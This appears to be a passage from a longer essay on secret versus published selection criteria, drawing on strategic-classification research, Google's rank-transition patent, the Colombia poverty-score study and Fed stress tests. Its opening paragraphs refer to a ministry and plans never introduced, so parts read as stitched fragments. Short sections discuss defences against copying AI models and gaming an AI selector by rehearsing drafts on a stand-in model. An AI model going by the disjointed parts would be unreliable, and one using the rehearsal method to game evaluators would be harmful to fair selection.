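The classic model of a decision-maker whose goals really change is Cukierman and Meltzer's model of a central bank, *A Theory of Ambiguity, Credibility, and Inflation under Discretion and Asymmetric Information* (1986). The policymaker likes to stimulate the economy by creating more money than people expect, but dislikes money growth itself. The weight he gives each aim shifts randomly over time. Only he knows his current priorities, so the public has to keep inferring them from his actions.

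A policymaker can surprise people only if they have not guessed his intentions, so what the public learns affects what he can achieve. In *Credibility and the Value of Information Transmission*, Baraq and Salmon analyze a version in which he anticipates this. They find that the best policy can't be separated from how the public learns about his preferences.

A simple calculation shows how much protection such changes give. Suppose each round lets the office estimate the weight on savings with a typical error of 0.10. If the weight is fixed, averaging the estimates from 100 rounds reduces the error to 0.01. If the weight also drifts by about 0.01 per round in a random direction, the office can't get the error below about 0.03, however many rounds it observes. That is the error it would reach after ten rounds with a fixed weight, and it is small enough to show that savings (weight 0.30) probably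 matter more than equality (weight 0.20).

Larger changes hide more, but if the ministry changes its weights only to stay unpredictable, it will choose plans by standards it doesn't hold. If it swaps the weights on savings and growth for a year, the road plan's total falls from 6.00 to 5.90, so it fails, while the tram line's total rises from 5.95 to 6.15, so it passes. Both decisions are wrong by the ministry's real standards. Offices that have spent years preparing a plan also lose out through no fault of their own.

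### Google's misleading delays

A selector can instead keep its criteria and disguise how it responds to changes. Google describes this in a patent on "rank transition functions", based on a 2005 application.

Suppose a website owner adds links or keywords that should raise a page's score from 0.60 to 0.66. Ordinarily the score would change as soon as Google recalculated it, and the owner would know the trick had worked. With a transition function, the score may rise gradually over about 70 days, fall for the first 20 days before rising, or move at random. In each case it is supposed to end up at 0.66.

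The delay also helps identify manipulators. An owner who sees the page fall may undo the changes, and one who sees nothing happen may add more keywords. Google could compare these reactions with the artificial movements in the score. If a page looked suspicious, Google could make its score swing more widely and watch how the owner reacted.

Search Engine Journal reports that the U.S. patent office approved one version of the patent in 2012 and a similar one in 2014. Its writer believes everyone in search engine optimization has experienced the effect, but the patents don't establish that Google ever used the method. Owners who know about it can wait for the score to settle before drawing conclusions. Legitimate changes also move rankings, according to the patent, so someone who honestly improved a page could see it fall and undo the improvement.

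### Whether a public body may use decoys

A *decoy* is a decision, score or reason that doesn't follow from the selector's criteria and is meant to mislead people about them. The temporary drop described in Google's patent is a decoy, but a central bank that decides differently because its priorities have changed is not using one.

Google can correct a page's rank after 70 days. A ministry that holds one competition a year would have to reject a plan it considered good enough, or accept one it didn't, without being able to correct the decision later. It could use a milder decoy, such as asking for figures it never considers, but every applicant would waste time providing them.

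Whether the law allows decoys will depend on the country and the type of decision, but they seem very hard to defend in a public body. An office given a false reason, rather than none, may spend public money fixing something that was never a problem. In cases about personal data, the EU court has already held that people can demand to know the procedure and principles actually applied. If a ministry has to tell a court the truth, the first lawsuit may expose the decoy.

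Changing the criteria is easier to justify if the ministry's goals have really changed. The ministry could announce the shift in priorities without publishing the new weights, so that offices at least know not to rely on old decisions.

### Spotting probes

Companies that sell access to AI models also try to detect and obstruct people who are copying the models. Zhao and colleagues list defenses that include monitoring for suspicious queries, limiting access, altering outputs, watermarking and differential privacy. They describe the field as fragmented and say that protecting a model without making it less useful is particularly difficult, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

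Some of these defenses don't fit a ministry. A *watermark* is a hidden pattern in a model's answers that can reveal when someone has trained a copy on them. It doesn't stop the copying, and a transport office would keep its reconstruction private, so the ministry couldn't check it for the watermark. *Differential privacy* adds noise so that the output hardly depends on any one person's data. This protects the people in a dataset, but the criteria affect every decision, so a proposer can still learn them from the decisions as a whole.

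Monitoring is more relevant, because an AI selector could easily compare each new plan with every earlier one and detect the near-identical plans that a line search produces. Comparing submissions across offices might also catch a group that split the search but used the same base plan. But there may be no suspicious pattern if each office sends a different, genuine plan, or if a single office submits one real plan a year and studies the results. Monitoring also can't detect rehearsals on a stand-in model.

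False alarms are also likely to be a problem. Suppose the ministry receives 200 plans, five of which are probes. A detector that catches 80% of probes and wrongly flags 5% of honest plans would flag four probes and about ten honest plans. If the ministry rejected everything flagged, most of the offices it punished would be innocent. An office that carefully revised a rejected plan might be especially likely to be flagged.

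The ministry could make probes expensive, for instance by requiring a deposit or a binding promise to build any plan it accepts, so that it would not need to identify them. This would deter frivolous submissions, but small towns would find it harder to afford than large ones.

| Measure | Cost in decision quality | Cost in fairness | Cost in accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions without scores, or rounded scores | Offices drop plans that need only small repairs | Hardest on occasional applicants | Errors in scoring are harder to find |
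| Delayed scores and reasons | Offices repeat mistakes in the meantime | Newcomers wait longest to learn | Challenges may come too late |
| Caps on submissions | Good second ideas never reach the ministry | Favors offices that share results | Little |
| The Ladder | Small in the contest that tested it | Extra accounts give an advantage | Most submissions get no new score |
| Random decisions | Some good plans lose and some poor ones win | Identical plans get different outcomes | Mistakes are hard to tell from bad luck |
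| Noisy information | Less accurate if few proposers would have gamed | Can improve fairness between groups | Little, if the ministry explains the noise |
| Changing criteria to confuse proposers | Choices depart from the ministry's real goals | The outcome depends on the year | Past decisions are no guide |
| Decoys | Some decisions are deliberately wrong | Honest offices pay for false leads | Stated reasons are untrue |
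| Probe detection | Rejects some honest plans | Careful revision looks suspicious | The ministry may not want to reveal its evidence |

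## Whether secrecy improves the selector's choices

All of these measures burden the ministry, and they are justified only if secret criteria lead it to fund better plans. An office that has built a roughly correct reconstruction of the criteria will probably act on it, and small errors in the reconstruction can do more damage than full knowledge would. This weakens the original case for secrecy, which depended on an office mostly leaving its plan alone when it was unsure of the criteria.

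### Acting on a slightly wrong guess

Suppose the ministry wants to fund every plan with an honest total of at least 6. Offices can inflate a total with cosmetic changes, but acceptance isn't worth inflating it by more than one point. If the ministry publishes a threshold of 6, plans with honest totals between 5 and 6 will get through. If it publishes a threshold of 7 instead, it will fund exactly the plans it wants, because a plan needs an honest total of at least 6 to reach 7. But offices will then have to inflate good plans with honest totals between 6 and 7.

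Now suppose the ministry keeps the threshold of 7 secret. It receives 1,000 plans with honest totals spread evenly from 4 to 9, and the offices estimate the threshold from past decisions.

| Offices' estimate of the threshold | Honest totals on which the estimate gives the wrong decision | Good plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | None | 0 |
| 6.9 | 6.9 to 7.0 (20 plans) | 200 |
| 7.1 | 7.0 to 7.1 (20 plans) | 20 |

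An estimate of 6.9 has a fidelity of 98% on the unaltered plans, yet it causes every good plan below 7 to be rejected. Most of the offices with these plans raise their totals only to 6.9. An estimate of 7.1 does much less harm. Offices with totals between 6.0 and 6.1 give up because they think the threshold is out of reach, and a few others do unnecessary work, but the rest pass.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the selector's loss the *price of opacity*. Let f be the selector's rule and f̂ the proposers' reconstruction of it. Then

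price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

where err is the share of wrong decisions. The first rule in each bracket makes the decisions, and the second is the one proposers respond to. In the example, the price is 20 percentage points if offices guess 6.9 and 2 points if they guess 7.1.

The cases on which f and f̂ disagree form the *disagreement region*, which contains 20 plans in the example. The *enlargement set* contains every plan whose final decision depends on whether its proposer responds to f or to f̂. With an estimate of 6.9, it contains 200 plans. It can be much larger than the disagreement region because proposers make the smallest change they think will work. This puts many plans next to the threshold, where a small error in the estimate can change the decision.

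Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone in the enlargement set would pass if the rule were public and fails when it is secret. Some of them may deserve to fail, in which case secrecy corrects a mistake. But secrecy can't correct more mistakes than the public rule would have made. If the enlargement set is more than twice as large as the public rule's error, the new mistakes must therefore outnumber the corrections. This is their sufficient condition for a positive price:

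P(enlargement set) > 2 × err(f\*, f\*) + 2ε₁

Here f\* is the best available public rule, and ε₁ is the extra error of the rule the selector learned from its data. If the public rule would be wrong about 5% of plans, an enlargement set of more than 10% guarantees that secrecy makes the selector less accurate. With a smaller set, the result could go either way. Ghalme and colleagues also simulate a case in which secrecy clearly makes the selector more accurate however much applicants learn, so secrecy can help even when people respond to it imperfectly.

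The loss from secrecy applies to what Ghalme and colleagues call an optimistic firm, which designs its rule for people who know it and then hides it. If the ministry knew that offices had guessed a threshold of 6.9, it could lower its real threshold to 6.9 and would then wrongly accept only the 20 plans between 5.9 and 6.0. Ghalme and colleagues show more generally that a selector can learn a good rule if it knows how people will respond. Hiding the criteria makes the offices' responses harder for the ministry to predict.

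### The Prosper loans

Ghalme and colleagues measured how much secrecy reduces accuracy, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending website. They used six features that a borrower might be able to change, including available credit, the amount requested and the number of credit inquiries. They counted a request as good if Prosper had given it one of its top three credit grades. An ordinary linear rule classified 84% of requests correctly when borrowers didn't change their features.

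The researchers then simulated applicants who changed their features to get approved. When applicants knew the rule, Hardt and colleagues' gaming-resistant method was about as accurate as the ordinary rule had been without gaming. The method uses a higher threshold to account for applicants improving their scores, so it makes more mistakes when they fail to do so correctly.

Secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had to infer the rule from a few past decisions, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096. Some applicants who saw 128 decisions changed their features in seemingly arbitrary directions. Most who saw 1,024 moved in the right direction, but many stopped just short of the threshold.

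A careful applicant would aim slightly above its estimate of the cutoff. In the worked example, an office that guessed 6.9 and added a margin of 0.2 would pass. Ghalme and colleagues also tested this approach, and it reduced the extra error caused by secrecy when applicants had seen many decisions. Eliminating that extra error took about 1,000 decisions and a safety margin worth 10% of the most an applicant would spend.

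The experiment shows that the problem can persist even with realistic features and far more examples than a transport office is likely to have. It doesn't show that secrecy caused Prosper to make bad loans, because the applicants' behavior was simulated and the grades were Prosper's own predictions of risk. The data also included only loan requests that had attracted enough money from lenders.

### People with fewer examples to learn from

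Secrecy affects proposers unequally because they don't all see the same decisions. In the Prosper simulations, about half of the good applicants who would have passed under a public rule were refused when applicants had seen only a few decisions.

Prosper used to have a social network, which let Ghalme and colleagues simulate what particular users could have learned from their friends and friends of friends. One well-connected user correctly inferred that she would be approved and changed nothing. Another would also have been approved without changes, but most of the people she could learn from had been refused, so she changed her features and was refused as a result. A third could have gained approval with a reasonable amount of effort but wrongly concluded that it would take too much.

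A transport office with no consultancy and few neighbors could easily make the same mistakes.

Unequal information can also make some proposals worse. Suppose a point on savings adds 1.0 to a plan's true quality and a point on emissions cuts adds 1.1, but the ministry gives savings twice the weight of emissions cuts because most offices can easily make real savings. One group of offices has only seen plans in which every extra point on savings came with one point less on emissions cuts. They can infer that this trade raises the score, but not each criterion's weight. If they make the trade, their scores rise while the true quality of their plans falls by 0.1 for each point traded.

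Bechavod and colleagues prove that a group's true quality can fall even when the selector picks the weights that produce the most total improvement across all groups. Every group is sure to improve in some cases, such as when improving is about equally hard for all of them or when what they know overlaps very little. The selector can't always avoid declines by using a different rule for each group, because regulators often require one rule for everyone.

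### Responding to last year's criteria

A ministry might keep its current criteria secret but publish them after each competition, as universities do when they release past admission cutoffs. This seems like a reasonable compromise between secrecy and accountability. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study what happens when proposers respond to past rules like these while the selector is still learning which rule is best.

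In this model, proposers arrive one at a time. Each can change its proposal into a limited number of other forms and picks the form that looks best under a weighted average of all past rules. The latest rule has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1. When γ is near 0, proposers consider almost only the latest rule. When it is near 1, they give almost equal weight to every past rule.

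Suppose each office can submit either a savings version or an emissions version of its plan. The ministry has accepted only savings versions for many years, then realizes that this was a mistake and switches to emissions versions. If γ is 0.9, the new rule's share of the total weight after n rounds is about

1 − 0.9ⁿ

This first exceeds one half after seven rounds. Until then, offices with good plans keep submitting the savings version, and the ministry keeps rejecting it. If γ is 0.99, the offices take 69 rounds to switch. If the ministry had announced the new rule, they could have switched immediately.

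Shao and colleagues prove that responses to old rules can multiply the selector's worst-case number of mistakes by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The factor is limited, because a cautious selector can keep its mistakes roughly proportional to the number of rules it is considering.

In other cases, the factor is k_in, the largest number of different plans that can be made to look the same. An office that knows it can't pass has no reason to change its plan, so the ministry sees the original. If the ministry later learns that the plan was good, it can correct its rule. An office that is guessing at the rule may change its plan anyway. If five plans can end up in the same altered form, the ministry can't tell which of the five it should have accepted.

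Shao and colleagues show that each factor is unavoidable in some settings, and that a suitable method keeps the increase to roughly the product of the two. They leave open whether both factors can apply in full at the same time. They also find that if proposers use certain common learning methods that occasionally try a second-best option, a selector choosing between only two rules may keep making mistakes forever.

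These results assume the worst case, in which proposers arrive in the least helpful order and break ties in the least helpful way. They also assume that the selector doesn't randomize, that one of the rules it is considering would make no mistakes if everyone responded to it, and that the selector finds out after each decision whether the proposal was really good. A ministry will rarely find out whether a bus network it refused to fund would have worked, so it would learn more slowly than the selector in the model, with or without secrecy.

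The result still suggests that changing criteria to stay unpredictable is risky. If the ministry changes its criteria often and offices keep following the old ones, its secrecy prevents good offices from submitting the plans it wants.

### Models in which secrecy helps

*Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) defines the *price of transparency* as the selector's cost when people know the rule and respond to it, divided by its cost when the rule is hidden. A value of 1.5 would mean that publishing the rule raises the selector's cost by half. The comparison assumes that people can behave strategically only if they know the rule. That may be true for a new selector with no record, but it becomes less plausible as the selector publishes more decisions.

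In *AI in Action*, Waizmann (2025) finds that secrecy can help even when people are strategic. In one of his examples, a retailer uses a learning algorithm to choose between good in-house customer service and poor outsourced service. A customer with a defective product can ask for a repair or return it. The payoffs in the state of the economy that causes the problem are as follows.

| | Customer asks for a repair | Customer returns the product |
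|---|---|---|
| **Good service** | Retailer 2, customer 3 | Retailer 0, customer 2 |
| **Poor service** | Retailer 3, customer 0 | Retailer 1, customer 1 |

The retailer's algorithm tries both good and poor service and increasingly chooses the one that has earned more. Customers get a fairly reliable but imperfect sign of the service quality before they decide whether to return the product. If they can also see everything the algorithm has learned from, they can predict its next choice. Once they expect poor service, they dismiss any sign of good service as a fluke and return the product. Good service then earns the retailer nothing, so the algorithm learns to avoid it, and the retailer can get stuck with a payoff of 1.

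If customers can't see the algorithm's past results or the state of the economy, they have to rely on the sign. They ask for a repair when the service looks good, so the algorithm learns that good service is profitable. Both sides are better off, with payoffs of about 2 for the retailer and about 3 for the customer.

Waizmann proves that such an algorithm learns the firm's best policy in the long run if the customers' signs are precise enough and the algorithm knows things about its own payoffs that customers don't. Each of its actions must also be clearly the best in some circumstances, so that customers can never be sure what it will do. If customers could see the service quality perfectly, hiding the past results would make no difference.

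The secrecy in Waizmann's model differs from the ministry's. His firm hides the data its algorithm learned from, but customers can see fairly well what the algorithm is doing now. A ministry would come closest to this by showing offices its current criteria while withholding the results of past projects. The customers also don't disguise anything to be chosen, so the model is of little use for understanding gaming.

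### When publishing the criteria improves the plans

The models of gaming above treat changes to a proposal as cosmetic. If proposers can also make real improvements, publishing the criteria may help the selector even when it makes some of them useless.

Suppose half of the transport offices are well run and half are badly run, and the ministry wants to fund only the well-run ones. It secretly favors plans with a long section on public consultation, because 80% of well-run offices write one and only 20% of badly run offices do. It therefore makes the right decision 80% of the time. If it published this criterion, every office would add a long section, since writing one is easy, and the ministry could no longer use it to tell well-run offices from badly run ones.

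But the ministry could publish a different requirement, such as a detailed engineering survey. Suppose the survey costs a well-run office 1 and a badly run office 3. Acceptance is still worth 2 more than rejection, so only the well-run offices will commission a survey. The ministry will be right every time, and the plans it funds will also be better engineered.

The offices are worse off. Under the secret rule, a well-run office was accepted 80% of the time at no extra cost, for an average payoff of 0.6. Now it gets 1 for acceptance but pays 1 for the survey, for a payoff of 0. Badly run offices also lose, because none is now accepted by luck.

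This works only because the survey is cheaper for good offices. If it cost every office 1, all of them would commission one and the ministry could no longer tell which were good, though it would receive better plans. If it cost every office 3, none would commission one.

### What the models disagree about

The models reach opposite conclusions largely because they hide different things and make different assumptions about how people respond.

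| Model | What outsiders can't see | How they respond | Effect of secrecy on the selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyol and colleagues | The rule | They don't | Avoids the cost of gaming |
| Ghalme and colleagues | The rule | They act on an imperfect estimate | Often harmful, sometimes helpful |
| Shao and colleagues | The current rule | They act on past rules | More mistakes in the worst case |
| Waizmann | What the algorithm has learned from | They react to signs of its current action | Higher long-run profit |

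The weakest assumption for policy proposals seems to be that people won't respond to a hidden rule. Even the job applicants discussed at the start tailored their behavior to criteria they had only imagined. Secrecy looks more promising if the selector decides only once, or if people who guess wrong do nothing as a result. The models offer much less support for a permanent ministry that has published its decisions for years and still designs its criteria as if offices knew them exactly.

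### Evidence from Kenya and Colombia

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight compared hidden and disclosed rules in a field experiment in Kenya. To build rules that would remain useful after people learned them, they accounted for how hard it is for people to change each behavior a rule uses. These rules outperformed ones built by standard methods. A selector may therefore be able to build a rule that still works once published, rather than having to choose between hiding a fragile rule and publishing it.

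Colombia's poverty score shows what can happen when people learn a rule that is easy to manipulate. Households that scored below a threshold were eligible for government benefits such as health insurance. Without manipulation, there should be about as many households just below the threshold as just above it. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that after local officials received the formula, a sharp break in the number of households appeared exactly at the threshold. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. The 2010 version of the paper reports that some households had their scores lowered.

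This is good evidence that secrecy had been preventing one kind of manipulation. The timing fits, and aiming so precisely at a threshold would be hard without knowing how the score worked. But even before the release, some local politicians had manipulated the program without needing the formula, by timing household interviews around elections.

The study is weaker evidence about publishing criteria to everyone, because the formula went to local officials, some of whom had political reasons to make more people eligible. A ministry that published its formula but collected the data itself would face a different risk. It could also check its own records for the same pattern. If many more plans scored just above 6 than just below it, someone had probably been aiming at the threshold.

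### When disclosure leads to gaming

Cofone and Strandburg argue that institutions exaggerate the danger of disclosure. Selectors rarely observe what they really care about, so they use *proxies*, which are measurable features that go along with it. In their analysis, disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if three things are true:

- The proxy is only loosely connected to what the selector cares about.
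- People can change the proxy easily enough for it to be worthwhile.
- The changes lead to wrong decisions.

The third condition rules out genuine improvement and changes that correct an error, as when somebody with a good payment history takes steps to make it visible to a lender. Cofone and Strandburg add that most people can't falsify the data about them directly and have to change their behavior, which is often slow and expensive.

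Policy proposals are exposed to gaming because the proposer writes much of the data. A transport office, for example, can change its savings estimate in an afternoon. In the worked example, how easily the office could game each criterion depends mainly on who supplies the figures.

| Criterion | How an office could raise its score without a better plan | What the ministry could do |
|---|---|---|
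| Savings | Push a repair bill beyond the period covered | Count costs over the whole life of the project |
| Growth | Assume that more businesses will move to the area | Use one forecast for all plans |
| Equality | Difficult if the score depends on who lives near the route | Publish the formula |
| Emissions cuts | Assume that more drivers will switch to the bus | Supply the assumptions itself |
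| Public support | Ask leading questions in a survey | Commission the survey itself |

After these changes, the ministry could publish most of its criteria with little risk. It might still withhold some details, such as the exact wording of the next survey. Cofone and Strandburg likewise stress that disclosure can be partial. Full disclosure is also safer when criteria are hard to fake, such as a clean payment record in SCHUFA's 2026 score.

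An AI selector that reads whole proposals may also respond to features nobody chose as criteria, such as whether the conclusion comes first. These would fail all three parts of the test, since they carry little information about a policy, are very easy to change and could decide a close contest. The ministry might not know that the selector responds to them. Cofone and Strandburg expect complexity to make machine-learning systems harder to game, but an office that can test drafts on a similar model doesn't need to understand how the selector works.

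They also warn that selectors have interests of their own. A selector can deal with gaming by finding better proxies, but keeping its criteria secret is often easier, and the people it judges bear much of the burden. A ministry may therefore cite gaming as its reason for secrecy when its real worry is that outsiders will discover how crude its criteria are.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

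The U.S. Federal Reserve has faced this choice for years in its *stress tests*, which estimate how the largest American banks would fare in a severe economic downturn. The results affect how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses. A bank is therefore like a proposer, and its mix of loans and investments is like a proposal, although the Fed rates banks instead of choosing among them.

The main argument for keeping the models secret was that banks with insight into them could "game the result" to lower their capital requirements, a concern described in Volkova's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. By Cofone and Strandburg's test, whether this is gaming depends on what a bank would do with the knowledge. If it sold risky loans because the model penalized them, it would become safer, as the Fed intends. But if it replaced them with equally risky assets whose risk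 the model underestimated, its requirement would fall without any reduction in risk. Many banks might also buy the same assets, so an error in the model would put all of them at risk together.

Banks can compare the Fed's results with their own forecasts every year, much as the transport office compares its reconstruction with past decisions. They also have far more money and expertise to spend on the problem. Yet their reconstructions don't seem to have given them reliable forecasts of their capital requirements. Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency* reproduces a statement from organizations that sued the Fed in December 2024, which complained that flawed models and a lack of transparency had caused unnecessary swings in those requirements. These organizations have an interest in lower requirements, but Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision,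 also criticized "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and the lack of a meaningful appeals process, according to Volkova.

Results can be volatile even if banks have reconstructed the models, because the scenarios change too. A bank with a perfect copy of last year's model still couldn't know this year's result in advance. A bank that can't predict its requirement has to hold extra capital or risk falling short. The plaintiffs argued that this uncertainty made credit scarcer and more expensive. If they are right, secrecy hurt borrowers as well as banks, although a bank regulator may want some extra caution.

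In an October 2025 memo, Federal Reserve staff asked the Board to approve publishing the Fed's supervisory stress test models for public comment (Federal Reserve, 2025). The proposal would also commit the Fed to a regular process for publishing its models and inviting comments on material changes. The formal notice, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), appeared on November 18 and also covered changes planned for the 2026 test. The Fed later extended the comment period.

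Hintze (2026), in *Fed’s Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as ‘Step in the Right Direction’*, reports that the Fed finalized the 2026 scenarios on February 4, while the broader disclosure rules were still open for comment. The Fed could still decide against publishing future models, but banks already have the ones it has released.
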